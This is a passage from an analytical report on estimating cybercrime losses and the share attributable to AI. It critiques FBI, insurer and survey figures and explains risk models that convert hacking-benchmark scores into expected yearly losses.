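Criminals usually collect ransoms in cryptocurrency, so researchers can add up the payments recorded on blockchains, which are public ledgers. One study that Clayton cites traced $16 million in ransoms from 2015 to 2017. It is hard to work out which accounts belong to a gang, and estimates for a single ransomware program, CryptoLocker, over five months ranged from $300,000 to $1.1 million. Ransoms are only a small part of the damage. Clayton thought that actual losses were several orders of magnitude higher than the $16 million. That could mean $1.6 billion or $16 billion, so even a perfect count of ransoms would leave the losses almost unknown. If more victims refuse to pay, traced ransoms will fall even if gangs do as much damage as before.

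### Pricing one attack

In late August 2025, a cyberattack stopped production at the car maker Jaguar Land Rover for several weeks. On 22 October the Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), an independent British body, estimated the cost to the UK at £1.9 billion (range £1.6–2.1 billion). The attack affected more than 5,000 organizations, and most of the cost was lost output at the company and its suppliers. The Centre's analysts add up six kinds of cost, including business interruption, emergency response and the rebuilding of computer systems (Infosecurity Magazine, *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*). The figure leaves out any ransom (IT Pro, *Former NCSC head says the Jaguar Land Rover attack*).

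This one estimate is dozens of times the $32 million in total losses that ransomware victims reported to the FBI for 2025, but most of the estimate is lost business, which the FBI's figure normally leaves out. Adding the two figures, or inferring a trend from one to the other, would therefore make no sense.

The estimate came quickly because the Centre used a model instead of waiting for accounts. That made the estimate uncertain, because the company was still recovering and the result depended on when production would return to normal. Early figures can be badly wrong. After malicious software hit the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, the first estimate of its loss was $255 million, and a later one was $84 million, according to Clayton. National losses may also be smaller than a company's own, since a customer who couldn't get a Jaguar may have bought another British-made car.

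The Centre grades events from one to five by cost and by how many they affect, and it gave this one a three. According to SC Magazine UK's *Cyber Events Now Assessed on Severity*, it considers only events that could cost more than £100 million, that affect several organizations and that it has enough information to assess. A hundred thousand frauds of £1,000 each would also cost £100 million, but the Centre wouldn't grade them. *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane* (Leiserson, 2025) urges the US and other countries to copy the Centre. They should, because no other source in the table estimates the cost of a large attack so soon, but they would still need surveys or complaints to track ordinary fraud.

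### Official attempts at better statistics

In 2022 the US Congress ordered a study of how to classify and measure cybercrime. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, published it in 2025 as *Cybercrime Classification and Measurement*. At least 13 federal agencies collect relevant data, but they share no definition of cybercrime and nobody combines their figures. The study defines cybercrime as crime in which computers, data and networks are central.

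Its main practical proposal is a marker that police would add to an ordinary crime record. The Ohio scam would still be counted as fraud, with a code showing what part computers played. This is better than a separate "cybercrime" category because analysts could see how much of all fraud has moved online. The National Academies panel expects local police to worry that such cases will make them look bad, since they can rarely solve them. It suggests a separate code for cases that the police could not have been expected to solve.

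Police records would still miss most cybercrime. The national household survey can reach victims of fraud and identity theft and record why they didn't go to the police, but it is poorly suited to measuring computer break-ins at companies. The government surveyed businesses about computer crime in 2006 and has not done so since. The panel recommends another survey if money allows. It also hopes a law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report major incidents and ransom payments will help, though the rules were not final when the panel wrote its report.

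The panel concludes that no single source can count cybercrime and that some organization should act as a clearinghouse, comparing the sources and explaining where they differ. The clearinghouse is its most useful idea, but the panel doesn't say who should run it, partly because it didn't want to impose an unfunded duty. The panel also wants officials to revise the categories as technologies such as AI develop. A marker for computer involvement won't show whether the criminal used an AI model, and the police often won't know.

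### Harm without a price

Anderson and colleagues include distress in their definition of direct losses but leave it out of their estimates, mainly because it is hard to measure. The British government figures they quote for robbery suggest how much this omission can matter. The average robber took £109, but the crime also cost £483 in health services, £1,011 in lost output and £3,048 in distress. The stolen money was about 2 percent of the total. That ratio would not be right for online fraud, because robbers threaten violence. But counting distress as zero is also wrong, because the man in Ohio lost someone he had taken for a friend as well as his savings.

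Lost time is easier to measure. In the 2006 identity theft survey, half of the victims spent about four hours or less resolving the problem, but one in ten spent at least 55 hours and one in twenty at least 130. The thief typically obtained $500, but the typical victim lost no money and would be counted as unharmed in statistics on victims' own financial losses.

Attacks on hospitals can do the worst of the damage that can't be measured in money. The National Academies panel asks how many victims to count when ransomware hits a hospital. The count could be one infected machine, every locked machine, or all the patients who can't get medicine or treatment. A patient whose cancer scan comes a month late will not appear in the hospital's insurance claim, and if the patient dies, doctors may never know whether the delay caused the death. Researchers could compare deaths and waiting times at attacked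 hospitals with those at similar hospitals in the same weeks. They should report the result as a number of patients, because in a total measured in money, the losses from one idle car factory could outweigh the harm to all of those patients.

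## How much reported loss can be attributed to AI

The FBI counted AI-related crime separately for the first time in its figures for 2025. People reported losses of $20.9 billion that year, of which $893 million (4.3 percent) came from 22,364 complaints that the bureau classed as AI-related (2.2 percent of all complaints). SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), a news report on the figures, calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". That may well be true of losses in which criminals used AI, but the losses that AI caused could be far above $893 million or close to zero.

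### What the FBI's AI tag counts

Fraud accounted for almost 85 percent of all reported losses, or $17.7 billion, according to Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026). HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that about 453,000 of just over a million complaints were about fraud.

In PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*, the AI-related complaints are those that "contained references to artificial intelligence". This label depends on what victims write, and victims who never suspected AI won't mention it.

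The tag can also overstate AI's role. A victim may later decide that a human caller's voice was a clone. Another may have paid for an "AI trading program" that never existed, and that complaint mentions AI even if the swindler didn't use it. Even when the scammer did use AI, it may not have affected the loss. Someone who translated a message with ChatGPT might have stolen the same amount using an ordinary translation program. SecureWorld and iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* both describe some of the tagged losses as "confirmed" AI cases, which is too strong a term for victims' reports. Under the graded case definition suggested earlier for AI-assisted fraud, most of these complaints would be "suspected" cases.

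The tagged share varies by type of crime. The totals below come from SecureWorld and from IC3, the FBI's complaint center, and the tagged amounts come from SecureWorld:

| Crime type, 2025 | All reported losses | AI-tagged losses | Tagged share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,648 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Employment fraud | $363 million | about $13 million | 3.6% |
| Confidence and romance scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
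| Business email compromise | $3,046 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| All types | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

These differences probably reflect how visible the AI was to victims as well as how much criminals used it. Investment scammers make fake videos of celebrities, and a victim can later learn that the videos were fake. An employee who pays a false invoice has usually seen only an email, which looks the same whether a person or a model wrote it.

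iTnews takes the low share for investment fraud as a sign that most victims can't recognize AI. That may be true, but the share would also be low if most of these frauds did not involve AI. The FBI's figures can't distinguish between the two.

AI-tagged complaints also report larger losses, averaging about $39,900 each, nearly twice the average for all complaints. But investment fraud, which causes large losses with or without AI, makes up 71 percent of the tagged losses and only 41 percent of losses overall, so the higher average doesn't show that AI doubles a victim's loss. A fair comparison would compare AI-tagged investment frauds with other investment frauds of the same kind.

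Total losses rose 26 percent from 2024, an increase of about $4.3 billion. Even if AI caused every tagged loss and there were no comparable losses in 2024, they would account for only about a fifth of that increase. Either something other than AI drove most of the growth, or the tag misses most of AI's effect. Greater awareness of AI scams could raise next year's tagged total.

### From involvement to cause

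Epidemiologists have a formula for the attributable fraction, the share of harm that would not have happened without a given cause. For AI and losses, it is

attributable fraction = p × (RR − 1) / RR

Here p is the share of losses in which criminals used AI. RR, the relative risk, is the size of those losses divided by what the same criminals would have taken without AI. If a gang steals $200,000 with AI and would have stolen $100,000 without it, RR is 2 and half of the $200,000 is attributable to AI. If the gang would have stolen $200,000 anyway, RR is 1 and none of the loss is attributable to AI.

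The first row of this table uses the FBI's tagged share. The second assumes that AI was really involved in 40 percent of the $20.9 billion:

| Share of losses involving AI | RR = 1 | RR = 1.25 | RR = 2 | RR = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% ($893 million) | 0 | $179 million | $447 million | $714 million |
| 40% ($8.35 billion) | 0 | $1.7 billion | $4.2 billion | $6.7 billion |

An assumption of 40 percent may be reasonable. Cryptocurrency investment fraud alone cost $7.2 billion in 2025, or 35 percent of all reported losses, and criminal organizations in Southeast Asia commit most of it, according to iTnews. All the scam-compound insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI reported using it daily. If nearly every such gang uses a model for something, p for this crime is close to 1, so better detection of AI use would add little to the estimate, which would depend almost entirely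 on RR.

Nobody has measured RR for actual losses. The experiments on phishing and scripted chat gave ratios from 1 to 4.5 for single steps of a scam, depending on the comparison. RR for losses could still be near 1 if extracting the money is the bottleneck.

A gang's gain from AI can also exceed the loss that AI adds for victims as a group, because other gangs would have robbed some of those victims anyway. Suppose that AI lets a gang double its takings from $1 million to $2 million, but $400,000 of the increase comes from people whom another gang would otherwise have robbed. The gang's RR is 2, which attributes 50 percent of its takings to AI. But victims as a group have lost only $600,000 more, so the share attributable to AI is 30 percent. The formula also leaves out losses that AI prevented, for example by helping a bank spot a suspicious payment.

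With the tagged share and an RR of 2, AI accounts for about 2 percent of reported losses. The total rose 26 percent in a year, so an effect that small would not be noticeable in it. The 20 percent effect in the second row might be noticeable, but other causes could also produce a rise that large.

### IBM's one in four

IBM (2026) classed one in four malicious breaches as AI-enabled. These breaches mostly involved deepfake impersonation and AI-enabled malware, and cost an average of $6 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, gathered the data from 602 organizations breached between March 2025 and February 2026.

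Every organization in the sample had a breach, so the study can't show whether AI makes a breach more likely. Its cost figures do allow a rough estimate of AI's share of the losses. If a quarter of all breaches were AI-enabled, the others would have cost about $4.65 million on average, and the AI-enabled ones $1.35 million (29 percent) more. If AI caused all of that extra cost but no extra breaches, AI would account for about 7 percent of the total cost. If none of the AI-enabled breaches would have happened without AI, it would account for 30 percent.

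The true figure could also be below 7 percent, because AI may not have caused the extra cost. AI-enabled attacks were concentrated in finance and energy, and the average breach at a financial company cost $6.3 million, more than the average AI-enabled breach. Attackers who can afford better tools may also choose richer targets. And a company that loses a lot of money is likely to pay for a thorough investigation, which is more likely to find traces of AI. Comparing breaches that were in the same industry and investigated equally thoroughly would remove some of these problems.

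The same study contains evidence of a cost that no breach figure includes. In May 2026, 456 of the organizations answered a follow-up, and 85 percent of them said they planned to spend more on security after learning what the newest models could do. In the original study, 64 percent planned to spend more after suffering a breach. The organizations may not follow through on these plans, but much of the added spending would be attributable to AI even if no attacker had used it yet.

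### Is AI in 84 percent of ransomware?

In October 2026, CBS News reported a much larger figure in *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. The headline applies the figure to attacks, while the first sentence applies it to "surveyed victims". The figure comes from the *Ransomware Risk Report* by Semperis, a company that sells protection for the systems that manage logins. Semperis says that 84 percent of attacks "weaponized AI in some way".

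The share of victims that report AI can exceed the share of attacks that involved it, because many victims suffer several attacks. *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees' homes and families* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a Semperis survey of 1,200 IT and security professionals at organizations that had suffered a successful ransomware attack. Of those organizations, 69 percent had suffered more than one within a year. Suppose that 100 organizations each suffer three attacks, and that 84 of them report AI in just one attack and the other 16 report none. Then 84 percent of the victims have experienced an AI attack, but only 28 percent of the attacks involved AI.

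Semperis also gives two smaller numbers. It reports that 40 percent of respondents were victims of an AI-based attack, and 44 percent said that attackers had exploited their own AI agents or systems. These add up to exactly 84, so the headline figure may simply be their sum. Adding them would be correct if respondents had to choose one answer. If they could choose both, and the two were unrelated, the share with at least one would be

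1 − (0.60 × 0.56) ≈ 66%

The two numbers also measure different problems. An intruder who steals files through a company's own AI assistant may not have used any AI of their own. The 40 percent figure is more relevant to whether better models help ransomware gangs, but it still relies on victims' judgment of what the attackers used.

Victims' answers in such surveys vary even on simpler questions. Semperis found that 59 percent of its respondents had paid a ransom. SecureWorld's *The Evolution of Ransomware in 2026* describes another 2026 survey, in which 48 percent had paid. Companies generally know whether they paid, so the gap probably comes from who took part and how the researchers asked. It is much harder for them to know whether an attacker used AI. The second survey also found that the median ransom payment had fallen from $1 million to $769,000 in a year, so if ransomware gangs did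 use more AI, the typical payment still did not grow.

The security company Proofpoint asked a question closer to RR. It surveyed 953 security staff in 12 countries (クラウド Watch, *日本企業の7割がランサムウェア感染の経験あり、支払っても約4割が追加要求に直面*, 2026), and two-thirds of ransomware victims said that AI had made the attack more effective (Palmer, *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness*, 2026). But victims see only the attack that happened, so they can't compare it with the same attack without AI.

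Investigators' findings make it hard to believe that AI runs most ransomware attacks. *3AM Hits European Schools* (Baciu, November 2026) describes an attack that a person and an AI agent carried out together, the first of its kind that Baciu's team at the security company Bitdefender had investigated. If the 84 percent figure is even roughly right, it must mostly reflect lighter uses of AI, such as writing emails or fixing code.

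In 2025 *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper by researchers at MIT's business school and the company Safe Security, attributed 80 percent of some 2,800 ransomware attacks from 2023 and 2024 to AI. That would be more than 2,200 attacks, whereas Miessler's public list has 32 AI-assisted cyberattacks of any kind for those two years. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont and others objected that the paper claimed, without evidence, that nearly every major ransomware gang used AI. MIT took the paper offline that autumn.

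### What insurers can see

Insurers know how many customers they have, so they can calculate a rate, which neither the FBI nor the ransomware surveys can do, but they mostly don't record whether AI was involved. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that businesses rank AI as their second biggest risk, but that it isn't among the top 20 causes in claims data. The insurer Allianz explains that AI losses are recorded under labels such as cyber or product liability, and that most insurers can't yet track them. Its expert calls the confirmed losses "the tip of the iceberg", but nobody can know how large the unconfirmed losses are when so few insurers track them. Allianz also includes AI losses that don't involve misuse, such as lawsuits over exaggerated claims about a company's AI.

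The insurer Coalition looks for AI's effect in the trends of different crimes, and its *Risk Intelligence Briefing* (2026) uses claims from more than 110,000 policyholders. Woods (2026), in *Viewpoint*, reports that the overall frequency of claims was fairly stable from 2022 through 2025, while AI models improved enormously. The exception was business email compromise, which became 30 percent more frequent in late 2025 and kept rising in 2026. Woods thinks automation is contributing, because models can now write the phishing messages, search the inboxes and find the valuable information, which people used to do themselves.

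If the frequency would have stayed flat without AI, the 30 percent rise means that

(1.30 − 1) / 1.30 ≈ 23%

of these claims are attributable to AI. The same fraction of the FBI's $3 billion in losses from business email compromise would be about $700 million, more than twenty times the $30 million that victims tagged. This is only an illustration, since Coalition counts break-ins to email inboxes and the FBI counts money. But it is notable that the crime with the lowest tagged share in the FBI's figures is the one where an insurer sees AI's clearest effect.

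The assumption that nothing else changed is doubtful, though. Woods cites EvilTokens, an AI-enabled phishing service that criminals can rent, but it appeared in February 2026, after the rise had begun, so it may have sustained the rise but can't have started it. Woods also describes a claim from 2026 in which an employee sent $190,000 to Hong Kong after a video call with a deepfake of a chief executive. The fraud clearly involved AI, but the whole $190,000 is attributable to AI only if an ordinary phone call and the same forged documents would have failed.

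### Marsh's two fortnights

The sharpest recent rise comes from Marsh, a broker that arranges insurance for businesses. Its clients reported 48 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of May 2026 and 105 in the last two weeks of October, according to Claims Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026). The ratio is 2.2. If incidents occur independently, the uncertainty from counting alone is roughly

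2.19 × exp(±1.96 × √(1/48 + 1/105)) = 1.6 to 3.1

If the underlying rate were the same in both periods, a gap this large would appear less than once in 100,000 comparisons. Chance is therefore a poor explanation unless the incidents came in clusters, as can happen when one attack on a software supplier hits many of its customers at once. If each attack hit five of Marsh's clients, the range would widen to about 1.0 to 4.7.

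Marsh gives incident figures for only two fortnights, leaving out about ten others between late May and late October. Figures for all of them would show whether incidents climbed steadily or jumped in one bad fortnight, and figures for the same weeks of 2025 would help rule out a seasonal pattern. Marsh also gives no client numbers, but growth in clients probably explains little of the increase, since analysts expected cyber insurance premiums worldwide to rise only 6.9 percent in 2026. Clients may have started to report smaller incidents after months of news about AI attacks.

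A single newly discovered flaw could matter more than any of this, as the SharePoint attacks of 2025 did in Cisco's cases.

Meredith Schnur, who leads Marsh's cyber practice in the US and Canada, told Reuters that "we could attribute AI to a significant number" of the incidents. Her team deals with the victims, so she is in a good position to judge, but she gave no number. If AI caused the whole increase, it would account for 57 of the 105 incidents in October, or 54 percent. But if clients had become 30 percent more willing to report and one mass campaign had added 20 incidents, Marsh would have seen about 82 incidents without AI, which leaves 23, or 22 percent, for AI. The rise fits the NCSC's observation of more AI-assisted attacks since September. AI probably contributed, but Marsh's two numbers aren't enough to work out how much.

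### Designs that could isolate AI's effect

Researchers can't randomly give criminals access to AI, but they can look for situations that resemble an experiment. Coalition's data suggest one, which is to compare a crime that AI should help a lot with one that it should help little. Suppose that email compromise rises 30 percent while the comparison crime rises 10 percent for reasons that affect both, such as an increase in the number of active criminals. The rise that needs an explanation is then

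1.30 / 1.10 ≈ 1.18

or 18 percent, and the attributable fraction falls from 23 to 15 percent. This works only if the two crimes would otherwise have followed the same trend. Analysts can check whether they did so in the years before the models improved. The result will be too low if AI also helps the comparison crime, and too high if criminals leave that crime for email compromise.

Researchers can also compare crime before and after successive model releases. If break-ins through software flaws rise soon after a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview becomes free to download, and frauds that need no exploit do not, the release is a plausible cause. A similar rise after each of several releases would be much better evidence. Developers now release models so often that the effects will overlap, and criminals may take months to adopt a new one, so researchers should decide in advance how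 long after a release they will still attribute a rise to it.

Comparing languages could give a cleaner test of AI's effect on fraud. Models could write convincing English before they could write many smaller languages well. Speakers of those languages may have had some protection because few foreign scammers could write to them. Researchers could check, for instance, whether fraud against Finnish speakers rose relative to fraud against English speakers once models wrote good Finnish. They would need loss data by language and a test of when models became good enough in each language. They would also have to separate the models' effect from that of ordinary translation software, which improved over the same years.

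Epidemiologists often compare people who fell ill with similar people who did not, and the same method could measure how persuasive AI is. In an invented study, researchers find 1,000 people who lost money to a scam message and 1,000 who received a scam message but lost nothing:

| | AI wrote the message | A person wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost money | 400 | 600 |
| Lost nothing | 250 | 750 |

The odds that AI wrote the message are 400/600 among victims and 250/750 among other recipients, which gives an odds ratio of 2. Because few recipients of scam messages pay, this ratio is close to the relative risk (RR). With p, the share of victims whose message was written by AI, at 40 percent and RR at 2, 20 percent of victims lost money because AI wrote the message. To find out whether AI wrote each message, researchers would need AI companies to search their logs for the text. They would also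 have to compare messages from similarly skilled gangs, in case the most skilled gangs also use AI the most.

That study would miss victims whom the criminal could reach only because AI made it easier to send more messages. Investigators' files could fill part of this gap. DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S‑RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026) reports that the consultancy S-RM handled more than 800 incidents in 2025. A firm with that many cases could record which steps the attackers automated and how many targets they tried.

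Interruptions to the services criminals use would test the effect on volume more directly, as the closure of a free web address service did for phishing in 2023. If police shut down EvilTokens, insurers could check whether break-ins to email inboxes fall in the following weeks. An outage at a large AI provider would be a better test, because its timing is unrelated to crime. Phone companies could count scam texts each hour before, during and after the outage. A drop would show how much scammers rely on the model from day to day, but would probably overstate the long-run effect, since a gang that permanently lost its chatbot could find another one or hire more people.

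## Models that convert test scores into expected losses

Comparisons of past losses can show AI's effect only after the harm. A laboratory that is deciding whether to release an AI model needs an estimate beforehand, when it has little to go on except test scores. A risk model gets from the scores to an expected yearly loss through a series of estimates about criminals and their victims. In its simplest form it multiplies four numbers:

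yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

Suppose 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, 2 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. Together, the attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, succeed 20 times and cause $10 million in losses.

Because the four numbers are multiplied together, harm would rise about fivefold (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1) if AI raised each of them by half, but a trial that measured only the chance of success would find a 1.5-fold uplift.

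### Why a tenfold gain can add 5 percent

AI can also make one part of an attack much faster and hardly change the total. If a gang's working time limits how many attacks it makes, then

attempts with AI / attempts without AI = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

where f is the share of the work that AI speeds up and s is how many times faster that work becomes. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If writing exploits takes 5 percent of an operation and AI does it ten times faster, the ratio is

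1 / (0.95 + 0.005) ≈ 1.047

so the gang makes 4.7 percent more attempts. Even an AI that wrote exploits instantly would add only 5.3 percent. The result is very different if AI speeds up most of the operation:

| Share of the work that AI does ten times faster | Attempts | Yearly harm in the example |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | $10 million |
| 5% | 1.05× | $10.5 million |
| 50% | 1.8× | $18 million |
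| 90% | 5.3× | $53 million |
| 99% | 9.2× | $92 million |
| 100% | 10× | $100 million |

Automating the first half of the work adds about $8 million in losses, and automating the second half adds $82 million. Harm could therefore stay nearly flat through several years of better test scores, then climb steeply as AI takes over the last steps that need people. The scam compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied seem to belong near the top of this table, since people still did most of the work there. The AI-run campaign against online shops belongs near the bottom, at least for the steps before the hacker had to turn access into money.

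The last row assumes that no other resource limits the attackers. A gang that attacks ten times as often also needs ten times as many victims worth attacking and a way to launder ten times as much money.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues built nine risk models on this formula in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Murray works at SaferAI, which develops methods for managing AI risk. The scenarios they model range from an amateur with a $1,000 budget who alters invoices to a leading state's cyber unit that steals missile designs, with ransomware gangs and power grid saboteurs in between.

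For each scenario the team first estimated yearly losses without AI. It published the full working for one of them, in which ransomware gangs break into small and medium-sized companies through flaws in internet-facing software:

| Quantity | Best guess | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | product of nine steps |
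| Ransom, averaged over payers and non-payers | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Cost of recovery | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |

Multiplying the best guesses gives about $102 million a year. The 6.4 percent is the product of the estimated chances of success for nine steps, which range from 50 to 90 percent. An AI that made the hardest step certain to succeed would only double the total, because the other eight could still fail. Making all nine certain would raise the total almost sixteenfold.

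To estimate the effect of AI, the team took tasks of increasing difficulty from two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. For each task, it asked estimators what the quantities would become if criminals had an AI that could do that task and every easier one. It then compared the best AI available in late 2025, which completed about 55 percent of Cybench and 12.5 percent of BountyBench, with a hypothetical AI that could reliably complete both. Given the 2026 test results, the strongest current models are probably closer to the hypothetical AI.

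The estimators gave ranges as well as best guesses, and the team combined these with a Monte Carlo simulation. The computer picks an estimator at random, draws a value for each quantity from that estimator's ranges, multiplies the values and records the loss. It does this 100,000 times. For the ransomware scenario the recorded losses were:

| AI available to the gangs | 5th percentile | Most common result | 95th percentile |
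|---|---|---|---|
| Best of late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Completes both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The top of the first range is about 200 times the bottom. The most common result nearly doubles between the two levels of AI, but that change is small compared with either range. The $102 million estimated without AI was calculated by multiplying best guesses together, while the $103 million comes from a simulation, so their similarity doesn't show that the AI of late 2025 added nothing.

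Expected losses were higher with late-2025 AI than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and they rose most for invoice fraud by amateurs. AI did not consistently favor weak or strong attackers, and no single quantity explained most of the increases. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main driver, although one would expect automation to affect it first. The estimators' reasons for this included the risk of attracting the police and a lack of infrastructure.

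In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, expected losses fell. Part of the explanation is that the estimators thought AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The rest is a side effect of the arithmetic. The simulation calculates the mean of such a quantity as

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose that without AI the loss per attack is most likely $1 million but could be anything from $0.5 million to $7.5 million, with a mean of $2 million. If an estimator keeps $1 million as the most likely loss but narrows the range to between $0.5 million and $1.5 million, the mean drops to $1 million and expected harm halves. Murray and colleagues report that their estimators often narrowed the ranges in this way.

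### Human and simulated experts

Human experts made the estimates for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware, because that scenario by itself required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. The team had approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For the other eight scenarios, the team asked an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five invented specialists, such as a malware analyst and a network defender. One human expert then checked the model's answers for implausible values.

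The ransomware scenario has estimates from both human and simulated experts. The simulated experts' estimates of the chances of success were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs were up to 70 percent lower. These differences also multiply, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The results for the other eight scenarios, which have only simulated estimates, may therefore be far too low. The human experts could also be wrong, since one of them gave a number that was a third of the estimate without AI, apparently because they overlooked that estimate.

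The benchmarks are a further weakness because neither tests deception. The largest increase, in invoice fraud, therefore depends on hacking scores that have little to do with writing a convincing email. For ransom negotiations, the team used Cybench because it contains cryptography puzzles, but conceded that neither benchmark was a good fit.

### Google DeepMind's search for bottlenecks

The table of tenfold gains depends on how much work each step of an attack takes, which a risk model built from chances of success doesn't show. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind focused on that work in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025). They started with more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks that Google's threat analysts had recorded. From these and other incident records, they chose seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing,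 malware and floods of traffic that knock websites offline.

They then divided each attack into seven stages, from researching the target to stealing the data, and looked for bottlenecks. For each stage, they considered the time, labor and expertise that attackers need, and how hard it is to repeat the stage on many targets. They compare the method to how economists measure inflation by tracking the prices of a fixed basket of goods. Here the basket consists of attacks, and it is a warning when a stage that required a lot of effort or expertise starts to require less.

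The 12,000 records show what attackers wanted from AI, but many of their attempts may have failed. The researchers used the activity of known state-linked groups to judge how likely each kind of attack was, and that activity is a poor guide to ordinary fraud.

Rodriguez and colleagues commissioned 50 new challenges to test the bottlenecks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an AI model from that winter, solved 12 of them. It did best on staying hidden and covering its tracks (40 percent solved) and worst on exploiting flaws (about 6 percent). Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) summarized the work in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*. They concluded that the AI of the time was unlikely to give attackers breakthrough abilities, and warned that most tests ignored evasion, where AI might help a lot.

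By late 2026 the pattern had reversed. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was much better at exploiting flaws than at evasion. The two sets of tests are too different to compare directly, but the reversal suggests that the bottleneck moves as AI improves, so defenders who rely on a 2025 analysis could focus on the wrong stage a year later.

DeepMind's method does not estimate harm, because a fall in cost does not by itself show how many more attacks will follow. Suppose an attempt has a 2 percent chance of earning a criminal $100,000, so it is worth $2,000 on average. If it costs $2,500, criminals will not attempt it. If AI cuts the cost to $1,500, it becomes profitable for everyone who can carry it out. This 40 percent cut could create a crime that hardly existed before, while a 90 percent cut in the cost of an already cheap attack might change very little.

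### Guesswork, defenders and linked steps

Critics can fairly object that the inputs to such models are opinions. The figure of ten ransomware gangs is an example. The team started with about 700 criminals and gangs that rent ransomware from its developers, and assumed that 200 of these were ten-person gangs. It then assumed that 40 percent of those attack companies of the right size, that 40 percent both steal and lock data, and that 29 percent break in through a software flaw:

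200 × 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.29 ≈ 9

But according to other sources on the team's list, data theft occurs in 83 to 96 percent of ransomware cases, though some of those cases may not have also involved locking the data. Replacing the second 40 percent with 83 percent would raise the number of gangs to about 19 and nearly double the expected loss.

Murray and colleagues reply that no objective data connect benchmark scores to these quantities. Experiments with and without AI would be better, but nobody can run one on a state's best spies or on an AI that doesn't exist yet. Nuclear engineers also rely on expert judgment where they lack data. In a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe a small test of their reviewers. They secretly falsified three of twelve probabilities before sending them to a cybersecurity expert, who objected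 to all three. The expert could spot planted errors, but his own estimates may still be inaccurate.

Another complaint is false precision, which is understandable given that one published table gives the $8.8 million to a hundredth of a cent. The team responds that numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree, whereas a claim that AI will "significantly" increase harm is hard to disprove. That is a good reason to publish the working, as the example of the 83 percent shows, but a weaker reason to use the totals. The team itself advises against basing decisions on them for now.

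The models also leave out how defenders respond. Murray and colleagues justify this by saying that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders, but with Claude Mythos Preview, selected companies got access first. The models also assume that criminals get past all of an AI's safeguards. The team replies that determined users still manage to do this, and that it could add the chance of getting access as another factor. As they stand, the results describe what criminals could do with full access to AI and no new defenses, so they are closer to a worst case than a forecast.

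The hardest technical problem is that the steps of an attack depend on one another. Suppose that half of all gangs are skilled and succeed at each of nine steps 90 percent of the time, and the other half succeed 50 percent of the time. The average for each step is 70 percent, and multiplying nine averages gives

0.7⁹ ≈ 4%

But the skilled gangs complete all nine steps 39 percent of the time and the others almost never do, so the true overall rate is about 19 percent, nearly five times the simple product. To avoid this error, the team asked experts for the chance of success at each step given success at the one before. That works if the experts remember that nearly all the gangs that reach the ninth step are skilled, which is hard to do while filling in 50 sets of estimates.

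The number of attackers also depends on the chance of success, since criminals take up profitable attacks. In their method paper, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model this. They also warn that their ranges describe uncertainty about the average loss, so the models probably underestimate harm where a few very large losses make up most of the total.

### Comparing predicted and recorded harm

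The method paper also proposes testing such models by comparing their predictions with recorded harm, which forecasters call backtesting. If a model predicts that AI will multiply yearly damage by ten, but consistently collected harm figures show no effect, analysts should conclude that the model is probably wrong and review its inputs.

Neither of the two papers reports such a comparison for the AI estimates, but the team checked one of its estimates for attacks without AI. The ten gangs in the ransomware scenario together have 100 members and would collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. At the same rate, the roughly 3,000 people in the business would collect $600 million. Traced ransom payments worldwide came to $813 million in 2024, so the estimate is at least the right order of magnitude. But ransoms are only a fifth of the loss in the model, and the check assumes that everyone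 in the business earns about the same.

Coalition's insurance claims allow a rough comparison for AI, since business email compromise rose in late 2025 while the overall frequency of claims stayed fairly stable. Invoice fraud, a form of business email compromise, is the scenario among the nine models in which late-2025 AI added most. This match is encouraging, but one out of nine could be luck. The simulated experts may also have been repeating a common expectation from their training data that AI would help with phishing, rather than making an independent prediction.

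The stable overall frequency doesn't refute the models either, because they assume that every attacker makes full use of AI. If only some do, the increase that analysts should expect is

observed multiplier = 1 + a × (M − 1)

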